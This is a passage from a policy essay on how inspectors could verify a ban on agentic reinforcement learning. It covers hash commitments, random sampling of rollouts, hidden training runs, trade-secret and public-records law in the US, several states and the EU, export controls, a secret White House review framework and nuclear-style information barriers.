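If the hashes match, the third rollout was in the tree from the beginning, and the inspector has learned nothing about the contents of the other three. In a tree of about a million rollouts, opening one takes 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes.

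A commitment shows that nobody has changed a record since the developer committed to it, but the record may already have been false, because an invented rollout also produces a valid hash. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) stored the training of small reinforcement learning agents in a hash-linked ledger and replayed the recorded actions exactly. Liu concluded that replay verifies the record but "cannot establish that the recorder was honest".

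### Commit first, then sample

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early design for verifying rules on large training runs that combines commitments with random inspection. Built-in software on each AI chip would copy the part of the model's weights in its memory at random moments and store a hash of the copy. The developer would keep a transcript of the training, made up of the hyperparameters, the data in order and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the whole model), and give the inspector hashes of it. The inspector would choose chips at random, read their stored hashes and ask for the transcript that explains each one. A computing cluster trusted by both sides would re-run parts of the transcript and report only whether they passed.

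The design relies on the training history determining the weights almost exactly, so a false history that leads to the same weights should be very hard to construct. Shavit did not prove this and left a provably secure method as an open problem. With a genuine transcript, the inspector could check many kinds of rules, including one on the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning.

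The developer must commit to its records before the inspector names the ones to check. Otherwise, the developer would only have to falsify the named records. A developer that commits first would have to falsify every record that might incriminate it, without knowing which tests the inspector will run.

Later researchers filled some of the gaps. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) had the developer commit in advance to the random seed used in training. Because models temporarily memorise data they have just seen, an inspector could also test whether a given item was really in the training data. These checks caught every attack known from earlier work. Baker and colleagues considered a developer that falsifies the code instead of the data, for example with a "training" program that overwrites the weights with values prepared elsewhere. They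 proposed checking that the code has the structure of real training, and described ways to monitor chips from outside when the inspector does not trust the chips' own software.

*OVIG* (2026), a design for customers who pay someone else to train a model, still uses the same basic order. The provider commits to the whole course of training, a committee then re-runs randomly chosen intervals, and the provider gets paid only if all of them pass.

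One gap affects the fictional developer. Shavit wanted developers to commit to their training data before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during training. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the idea to that case, and Baker and colleagues found that requiring a random data order fails there for the same reason. As a partial remedy, the developer can commit to the task list, the reward code and the random seed beforehand, then send the inspector a new Merkle root after every training step. A developer that wanted to falsify step 50's rollouts would have to do so before sending that step's root, while the run was still going. The roots for a 450-step run would take up about 14 kilobytes.

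### How many records to open

Suppose a fraction *f* of the committed rollouts break the rule and the inspector opens *k* of them at random. A single draw misses the violations with probability 1 − f. If the draws are independent, all *k* of them miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the probability of finding at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With violations in 1% of the rollouts and 300 draws, this gives 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.049, or about 95%.

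The total number of rollouts does not appear in the formula, so 300 draws work as well for 30 million rollouts as for 30,000. Rare violations are much harder to find. For 95% confidence, the inspector needs roughly 3/*f* draws, where *f* is the fraction of rollouts that break the rule, or 3,000 draws if one rollout in a thousand does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives a similar example for records of data-centre traffic, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting if it affects 0.1% of records. A sample of this size would almost certainly miss a single forbidden rollout among a million.

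The 95% means that if at least 1% of the rollouts had broken the rule, a sample of this size would have exposed the violation at least 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that the developer complied. The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, *f* is in effect 0.5%, and the probability of exposing the violation falls to 78%.

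The inspector has to sample individual rollouts rather than whole runs. If a developer made 20 runs and one was forbidden, an inspector who picked three runs at random and examined them perfectly would find the forbidden one only 15% of the time.

A program can search every committed rollout for tool calls, as the *Avalon-M1* audits suggest, so this check needs no sampling. Sampling is for checks that take a lot of time or compute, such as having a person read a rollout or re-running a stretch of training to see whether the record is genuine. Sampling also limits the inspector to seeing 300 tasks out of perhaps many thousands.

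Shavit applied the same reasoning to chips. A chip provides evidence only if it took part in the forbidden run and saved a copy of the weights during it, so *f* is the product of those two probabilities. To catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations with 90% probability, inspectors would have to examine roughly 770 chips a year at a company that owns 100,000. For a run of 3 × 10²³ operations, they would have to examine about 24,000. Reinforcement learning for a coding assistant could easily be smaller than either run, so inspecting chips at random would be a poor way to find it.

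### The run that nobody committed to

Even if the inspector checks every rollout under the developer's Merkle roots, re-runs the training and finds nothing wrong, the developer may have left out an agentic run carried out on other machines. Shavit acknowledged that disclosing hashed transcripts of its training runs would not prove that a company had trained no other models. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, likewise distinguishes between whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete.

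Completeness matters here because the rule is a prohibition. Baker and colleagues explain that if the law only required the developer to run a certain safety test, a genuine record of the test would be enough.

Commitments can help an inspector detect some hidden training runs. The developer can commit to the checkpoint at the beginning and end of each training stage. The inspector can then confirm that every stage starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the assistant on sale. A hidden run in the middle would break this chain. But the developer could train a second model by agentic reinforcement learning, have it write thousands of example solutions, and fine-tune the assistant on them. The chain would be intact, and the forbidden run would appear only as a file of training data of unexplained origin. The inspector should therefore ask where the fine-tuning examples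 came from and, if a model wrote them, which one.

If a run leaves no trace in the assistant, the inspector has to examine the computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify the register, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. At a developer that spends $10 million a month on computing, a run that cost as much as Xiaomi's $2.6 million of reinforcement learning would be about 2% of a year's total. To rule out such a run, the register would have to account for roughly 98% of that total. The run could also take place on rented machines that the register does not cover.

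Physical measurements provide some independent evidence. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a power meter outside the chips can reveal training hidden in a workload that the operator declared as ordinary use of a finished model. The test caught most hidden runs within a day. The best evasion method escaped detection in about one case in seven, and needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. The test would probably work less well on agentic reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating rollouts and so resembles ordinary use. The meter also wouldn't show whether the training was agentic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that without sensors on site, a verifier who had a power meter and had already checked numerical precision learned almost nothing more about hidden work by re-running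 the declared work. Network taps that record hashes of all traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose, would make it harder to get the results of a hidden run out of a known data centre, but they can't reveal a data centre the inspector doesn't know about.

The verdict should cover only what the inspector checked. An inspector who has checked only the committed records can certify that no scored episode in the listed runs contained a tool call. To certify that the developer did no agentic reinforcement learning, the inspector would also need evidence about the developer's other computing.

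## Securing legal protection for what is handed to a regulator

An inspector will need more than salted hashes, which reveal nothing to an outsider. The fictional developer also has to supply its declared recipe, a list of runs, its compute totals and perhaps 300 opened rollouts. If the inspector works for a government, copies of these may become public records that a competitor can request. Before sending anything, the developer should find out who may hold the material, who may ask for it, what happens after a leak, and whether sending it weakens the developer's legal claim to the secret.

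Sharing a trade secret with someone who has no duty of confidence ends its protection, as the US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), but sharing it with someone who has that duty does not. A developer that emails its reward code to an office with no duty to protect it may therefore have lost its rights, even if nobody ever asks for the file.

### Requests from the public

The Freedom of Information Act lets any person, including a competitor, ask a US federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from outside the government. For 45 years, most courts treated information as "confidential" only if its release was likely to cause substantial harm, usually to the owner's competitive position.

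The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps, and a grocers' association went to court to keep the figures private. The association won 6–3. According to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The grocers met both conditions. Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) notes that the government had long promised shops privacy to persuade them to join the programme.

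This test is easier for a training recipe to pass than the old one, because the developer has to show how it treats its reward code, using evidence such as access lists and staff agreements, and doesn't have to predict what a rival would do with the code. A network design that the developer's researchers have described at a conference would fail. The Court left open whether information can be confidential without an assurance, so a careful developer gets one in writing. Harm also still matters. Since 2016 an agency may generally withhold a record only if it foresees harm to an interest the exemption protects, and courts disagree about what that means for commercial secrets.

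Exemption 4 also has gaps:

- It permits an agency to withhold records but does not itself require it to.
- It covers what the agency obtained from outside. An inspector's own analysis may not qualify unless it reveals what the developer supplied.
- The agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret part.
- It gives no grounds for withholding records from Congress.

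The developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the record out of the agency's files. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not agency records, even though a federal agency had funded the group and had a right to obtain the data. For the same reason, rollouts that an inspector reads on the developer's premises and leaves there should be outside the Freedom of Information Act, though the Act would cover any notes the inspector takes back to the office.

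### Officials who disclose secrets

Under 18 U.S.C. 1905, it is a crime for a federal officer or employee to reveal, without legal authority, trade secrets learned through official work. A convicted official loses the job and faces up to a year in prison and a fine.

Section 1905 strengthens Exemption 4, because an agency that could choose to release a secret under the Freedom of Information Act would usually break section 1905 by doing so. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot sue under section 1905 but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release their information, which lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. Such a suit only works if the company learns of the decision in time, and a 1987 executive order tells agencies to notify companies before releasing information they have marked confidential.

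Section 1905 does not compensate the developer after a leak. It does not cover state officials, and it excludes most outside contractors, who would probably do much of the technical work in an AI inspection. It also describes people who hold office when they disclose information, so it may not cover a former official who tells a new employer. The developer could still sue that person for misappropriation if it learned of the disclosure.

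### When disclosure is a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. *Monsanto* established that trade secrets can be property of this kind. The company had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data in judging competitors' applications and to publish some of them. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Court divided the data by date:

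1. Before October 1972 the statute promised nothing about secrecy. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it, so there was no taking.
2. From then until the end of September 1978 the statute protected data that the applicant had marked as trade secrets. Using or disclosing those data against the promise would be a taking.
3. From October 1978 the statute said in advance how the agency could use and disclose data. A company that submitted data anyway, in exchange for a registration, had accepted those terms.

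A developer's legal position therefore depends heavily on the inspection law in force when it submits information. The developer has a good claim if that law guaranteed confidentiality and the government later broke the guarantee, but a much weaker one if the law allowed the agency to publish.

Legislators may not be able to avoid the problem by giving a warning, though. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to hand over their ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return. A developer would argue that its coding assistant is an ordinary product like raisins, while the government would argue that permission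 to sell it is a special benefit, as with a pesticide.

Courts use two tests for regulations that reduce the value of property without seizing it, according to Lawfare. If a rule wipes out all economically beneficial use, it is a taking. Otherwise, a court considers how much value was lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action it was. Lawfare adds that courts have rarely applied these tests to trade secrets. Publishing a developer's limit on turns would reduce the recipe's value only slightly, while publishing its environments could leave them with almost no value as secrets.

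Even a successful takings claim would only compensate the developer, not keep the recipe secret. The Court refused to block the disclosure of Monsanto's data because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that sued would have to prove what its secret had been worth, which is hard even with full access to the company's books. An unauthorised leak by an employee or a theft by a hacker is probably not a taking, because the government did not decide to disclose anything.

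### Three state laws on frontier AI

The federal Freedom of Information Act and section 1905 do not apply to state agencies, which have their own public-records laws. Three states have included confidentiality clauses in new AI statutes: *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

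| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Grounds for redacting published documents | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | The same |
| How long the developer keeps the unredacted text | Five years | Five years | Five years, but the audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years |
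| Outside auditor's access | No audit required | No audit required | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, employees' reports | Incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use | The same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
| Trade secrets when the regulator passes reports to other bodies | Regulator must "strongly consider" the risk | Regulator may consider the risk | Regulator must "strongly consider" the risk |

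The redaction clauses in all three states are almost identical. A developer may remove what is "necessary" to protect the listed interests, and it must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those interests allow. Under each clause, the developer makes the first decision about what is necessary.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to give state officials access to unredacted safety protocols and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Mondaq. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that it would also have required them to keep the unredacted protocol for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It drops the annual audit and the longer retention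 period, but it lets the new state office consider additional reporting requirements, so developers may have to submit more in the future.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. The developer then publishes the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions" and sends the state the redacted copy. If the state asks for the report, the Act again gives it access "with redactions". The regulator may therefore know less about a developer than the auditor does.

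The Illinois audit checks whether a developer follows the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, not how it trained its models. Its access clause would still suit the fictional law, because it gives the auditor whatever the task requires and lets the developer control where the material goes. However, the clause does not specify how strict the developer's restrictions may be. If they prevented an auditor from taking notes on 300 rollouts, the auditor would struggle to defend a finding about them.

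The public-records exemptions cover only the documents they list, and none lists reward code or rollouts, because none of these laws requires developers to hand them over. If California passed the fictional law without a new exemption, the developer would have to rely on the state's general protection for trade secrets. Drafting errors matter too. The Illinois exemption for employees' reports refers to section 30 of the Act, but the rules on those reports are in section 20.

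### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, so it raises the takings question more directly than a confidential inspection would. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, the law has no exception for trade secrets.

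xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague. The complaint about vagueness has some support in the text. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the statute as requiring a "high-level summary" that addresses the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them.

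On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and criticised its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). California similarly argues on appeal that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The state describes the summaries as ordinary commercial speech that helps consumers choose between products, as reported in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

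The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), and the disclosure duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the district judge has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends.

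xAI has meanwhile published a summary of its own, which names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI's summary is equally general. Neither would tell a competitor much about a data mixture. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, which is plausible for an unusual source but not for "the public internet".

The decision could affect inspections more through the First Amendment claim than the takings claim. *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case, lets governments fairly freely require businesses to disclose facts. xAI wants the courts to limit it to advertising and offers of sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that accepting this argument would cast doubt on many AI transparency requirements, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A law that let an inspector read records in confidence would probably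 be safer because it would not require publication, but a duty to publish the inspector's verdict could face the same challenge.

### The European Union

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The three American state laws do not require their regulators to delete data they no longer need.

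The Commission has broad powers over providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under Article 91 it can demand the technical documentation that the Act requires, which covers training methods and key design choices, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

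The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its transparency chapter includes a documentation form that shows which details are for the Commission's AI Office, which for national authorities, and which for companies that build on the model. Authorities receive their part only on request, and Article 78's confidentiality rules apply to it. Under the safety chapter, providers of the most capable models give the AI Office their risk reports with only the redactions that national security law requires. They publish a summary only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the transparency chapter.

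In Europe, the AI Office sees the full text and the public sees a summary, whereas regulators in California, New York and Illinois mostly see the same redacted documents as the public. The AI Office can therefore judge a developer's claims better, but a theft of its files would also reveal more.

European protection has gaps too. Article 78 sets no penalty for an official who leaks confidential information, although the EU treaties bind officials to secrecy even after they leave office and make the Union liable for damage its institutions cause. It also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements, and it preserves the exceptions in EU trade secret law for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

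Anyone in the EU can request the Commission's documents, and the Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A developer is unlikely to prevent disclosure with vague objections. In 2020 the EU's highest court allowed the European Medicines Agency to release a clinical study report because the drug company, PTC Therapeutics, had not explained specifically which passages would harm it if released. xAI had the same problem in California.

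### Too weak, or too secretive?

SB 53 puts very little of a training recipe at risk, although some lawyers think its protections are too weak. Andrea Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, objects that developers can make redactions only in documents they publish, even though many have promised partners to keep licensed information confidential. She reads the redaction clause correctly, and it does not cover the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the state, usually every three months. But the developer writes those summaries and can leave its recipe out of them, the law exempts them from public-records requests, and only staff with a specific need may read them.

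The complaint is stronger against a law that would send reward code to a government office. On the earlier estimates, a rival three months behind would pay about $17 million more to match a $30 million model. No single leaked detail is likely to be worth that much. But threatening an official with a year in prison would not compensate the developer for a leak, and the developer may never learn who was responsible.

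No regulator is publicly known to have leaked an AI training recipe, but this is weak evidence of safety because hardly any regulator has held one. Agencies have lost other secrets. Hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency in 2020 and took documents about the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine, some of which later appeared online. In 2016 intruders stole unpublished company results from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used them to make about $4 million. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US Internal Revenue Service, went to prison in 2024 for giving wealthy people's tax records to journalists. Confidentiality laws covered all of this material and allowed Littlejohn to be punished. Because such laws don't keep hackers out or make leaked information secret again, a developer is safer if the agency holds less.

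The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large technology companies restrict access to information about how they build their systems and that the public needs more of it. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI claims trade secret protection for personal data and copyrighted works it obtained from other people. That objection is fair for the works themselves, but a company's selection from public material can still be a secret.

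This second complaint is largely true of the state laws. A member of the public reading a redacted framework cannot tell whether the missing passage contains a trade secret or something embarrassing, and in California and New York no outsider has a routine right to check. A state attorney general could sue over a redaction that was not "necessary", but would first need some reason to suspect it. Illinois does better because its audit covers the Act's limits on redaction. The auditor can compare the two versions and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. However, the developer also redacts the auditor's report before the public or the state sees it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California, which has trusted companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, needs to strengthen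 its system for evaluating AI.

### A checklist for one submission

Suppose the fictional developer has to convince a US federal agency that it never rewarded an episode containing a tool call. It would take these steps, most of which would also work with a state or European regulator.

1. It gets a written assurance of confidentiality before it sends anything. The assurance cites the law that supports it, names the offices that will hold the material, and requires any contractor to accept the same duty. This secures the second condition in *Argus Leader*, and it supports a takings claim if the government later breaks its promise.

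2. It segregates the material into three groups. The agency receives the declared recipe, the Merkle roots, the number of rollouts, the list of runs and the compute totals. The inspector sees the reward code, the tool connections and the 300 sampled rollouts only on the developer's premises. The data mixture, the learning rates and the salts for unopened rollouts stay out of the inspection.

3. It marks each confidential passage and gives a reason. On the list of runs, for example, it marks the names that describe failed experiments, and states that it has never published them and that only its training staff can see them. It leaves the dates unmarked. A stamp on every page would invite the objection that sank xAI's motion and PTC's case.

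4. It supplies a public version with the marked passages removed. If someone requests the file, the agency then has something to release and does not have to guess which parts are sensitive.

5. It asks for at least ten working days' notice before any disclosure, so that it has time to bring a reverse-FOIA suit. The request also covers demands from courts, Congress and other agencies. The agency may be unable to refuse Congress, but it can pass on the developer's markings and ask the committee to respect them.

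6. It agrees on what happens after a suspected leak. The agency keeps a log of everyone who opens the file, tells the developer promptly which documents are affected, and preserves the evidence. Without a log, the developer would have little chance of proving who was responsible.

7. It settles return or destruction in advance. Federal agencies may destroy records only under approved schedules, so an official's informal promise to shred a file may be worthless. The developer can lend the most sensitive documents for reading instead. When it takes them back, the agency keeps a salted hash of each one and the developer keeps the originals and salts for at least five years, the minimum that the state laws set for redacted text. If anyone later disputes the verdict, the agency can check that the developer has produced the same documents.

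## Inspecting methods that a government treats as national-security secrets

The legal protections described so far are meant to stop a government from leaking a developer's secrets. A government may also want to keep a training method secret for its own reasons. In that case the developer may be unable to show the method to an inspector, even if it is willing to.

### How a private method could become a state secret

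Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets American officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. They must also be able to describe the harm that disclosure would do to national security. A training method that a company developed with its own staff and money does not normally meet the first condition, even if officials think the method is dangerous.

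A method developed under a defence contract or through joint research could qualify as a national-security secret. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs defence and intelligence agencies to help AI companies secure their technology, and this help could include joint research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

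Nuclear data are an exception to the ownership rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel, no matter who created the data. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to classify them first. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied the Act to a privately developed method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Act would cover weapon designs in a model's training data, but Congress would have to pass a new law to make AI training methods born secret.

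Secrecy orders can also restrict private inventions. If a defence agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Patent Office can forbid the inventor to disclose the invention for a year, and can renew the order. About 6,000 orders are in force. In 1978 the computer scientist George Davida received one for an encryption device he had invented at a university, but officials withdrew the order after protests. A developer can avoid these orders by not applying for a patent, and developers that protect reward code as a trade secret have no reason to apply.

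### Export controls

Export controls are more likely to interfere with an inspection, because they apply to private information and the government can impose them by letter. They also apply inside the United States, where showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A French inspector who reads controlled code on a screen in California has received an export. American citizens and permanent residents can read it freely.

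On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). It reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

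Mayer Brown calls the department's legal position novel. The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and it had advised in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The letter, however, treated access through an API as an export. While the letter was in force, a British laboratory would have needed a licence to test either model over the internet.

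The letter did not mention training methods, but export law defines "technology" to include information necessary for developing a controlled item. If the department put a model on its control list, parts of the model's training recipe could count as technology.

The list currently has no category for model weights. The previous administration created one in January 2025, but the government never enforced it and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The list has no special category for training methods either. Unpublished methods probably count as ordinary technology, which companies may send to most countries without a licence.

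This could change quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the Anthropic letter had not needed review by other agencies and that the bureau still has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models (S&P Global, 2026). Such letters are private, so outsiders may not know whether another developer has received one.

The table sets out how each kind of restriction would affect an inspection in the United States.

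| Restriction | Does it reach AI training methods now? | Who may inspect | Where the files may be opened | Sharing with an ally or treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Only methods the government owns, controls or commissioned | People with a security clearance and a need to know, nearly always citizens | Approved rooms and computers | Needs official approval, usually under a security agreement |
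| Born-secret rule | Only nuclear data within a recipe | People cleared for nuclear data | Approved rooms and computers | Needs a special agreement under the Atomic Energy Act |
| Secrecy order | Only methods in a patent application | People whom the order or a permit allows | Wherever the order or permit allows | Needs a permit |
| Export control | No special category, but a letter could create a control | Citizens and permanent residents, or foreigners with a licence | Anywhere in the country, if no unlicensed foreigner can see them | Needs a licence for controlled technology, but probably not for a bare verdict |

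If the fictional developer's methods came under export control, the developer could still send an allied regulator its Merkle roots and a "pass", since neither would help anyone build a model. It would need a licence to send the 300 opened rollouts. American export rules contain exceptions for items sent to the international nuclear and chemical-weapons inspectorates for official use, and an AI treaty body would need a similar exception.

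The location of the computers can matter too. A rule that took effect in November requires a licence for advanced American chips if the exporter knows that an overseas data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop those companies from using the chips remotely to train advanced models. The threshold is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent. An inspectorate could use an overseas data centre to re-execute short stretches of a Chinese developer's training without reaching that threshold, but not to re-execute a very large run.

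### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has also set up a review of private models under secret rules. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners". The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence.

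The review covers a model's capabilities rather than how the developer trained it, but the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture and training data. It also warns that storing sensitive details in federal systems could attract hackers. The government may classify its own test results even when the model is private, so a developer might be unable to show them to an independent inspector.

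The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but accounts differ on who had seen it by then. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that three AI companies had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August. After that briefing, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

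Journalists have learned a few details of the framework, including that it exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). In September, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they still did not know who reviews the models or how the government defines covered models. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer that also had to satisfy an allied regulator would need to know whether such sharing is allowed.

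The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the document on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Most of the other records were messages to AI companies about which partners could use a model early. The government said it had derived those partners' names from confidential customer lists.

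The national-security exemption covers only classified information. Yet Constantin reported in August that officials had classified the tests and thresholds but not the framework. Either that report was wrong or officials classified the framework afterwards, which the rules allow even after someone has requested a document.

Some of this secrecy has an obvious purpose. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile state that knew which companies had early access would know whom to hack.

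*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release their products, with no oversight from Congress or the public. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Companies that missed the briefing may also decline to take part because they know too little about the review, according to *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work, "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan, 2026).

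There is a good case for keeping the test questions, thresholds and partners' names secret, but the case for hiding the procedure is weak. Knowing how to request a review, who conducts it and how the government stores what it receives would not help anyone cheat, and a developer needs that information to judge whether its secrets would be safe.

### When the inspector comes from a rival state

Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty banning agentic reinforcement learning, and a Chinese inspector came to check the fictional developer. American officials would worry that the inspector might take home its reward design, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about American inspectors. In October 2026 China published a draft list of export controls that adds 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026)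 reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it exempts access through an API. If China adopted the draft unchanged, American inspectors could query many Chinese models remotely but might need a Chinese export licence to see how developers had trained them.

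Nuclear arms control has faced this problem for decades. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead can measure the radiation it emits, but a detailed measurement would reveal the weapon's design. Hosts may cover sensitive parts during chemical-weapons inspections, but this does not help when the inspector has to check the sensitive part itself.

The solution that weapons laboratories developed is an information barrier, a device that measures the object in detail but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built one together. It works roughly like this:

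1. The two sides agree on what to test, for example that the container holds plutonium, that the plutonium is weapons-grade, and that there is more than a certain mass of it.
2. They build several identical devices. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and another to take apart.
3. They try out the first device on harmless radioactive sources, to see that both lights work.
4. The host brings in the closed container. The device measures its radiation inside a shielded case with no outside connection.
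5. A simple processor compares the measurements with the agreed limits and turns on one of the lights.
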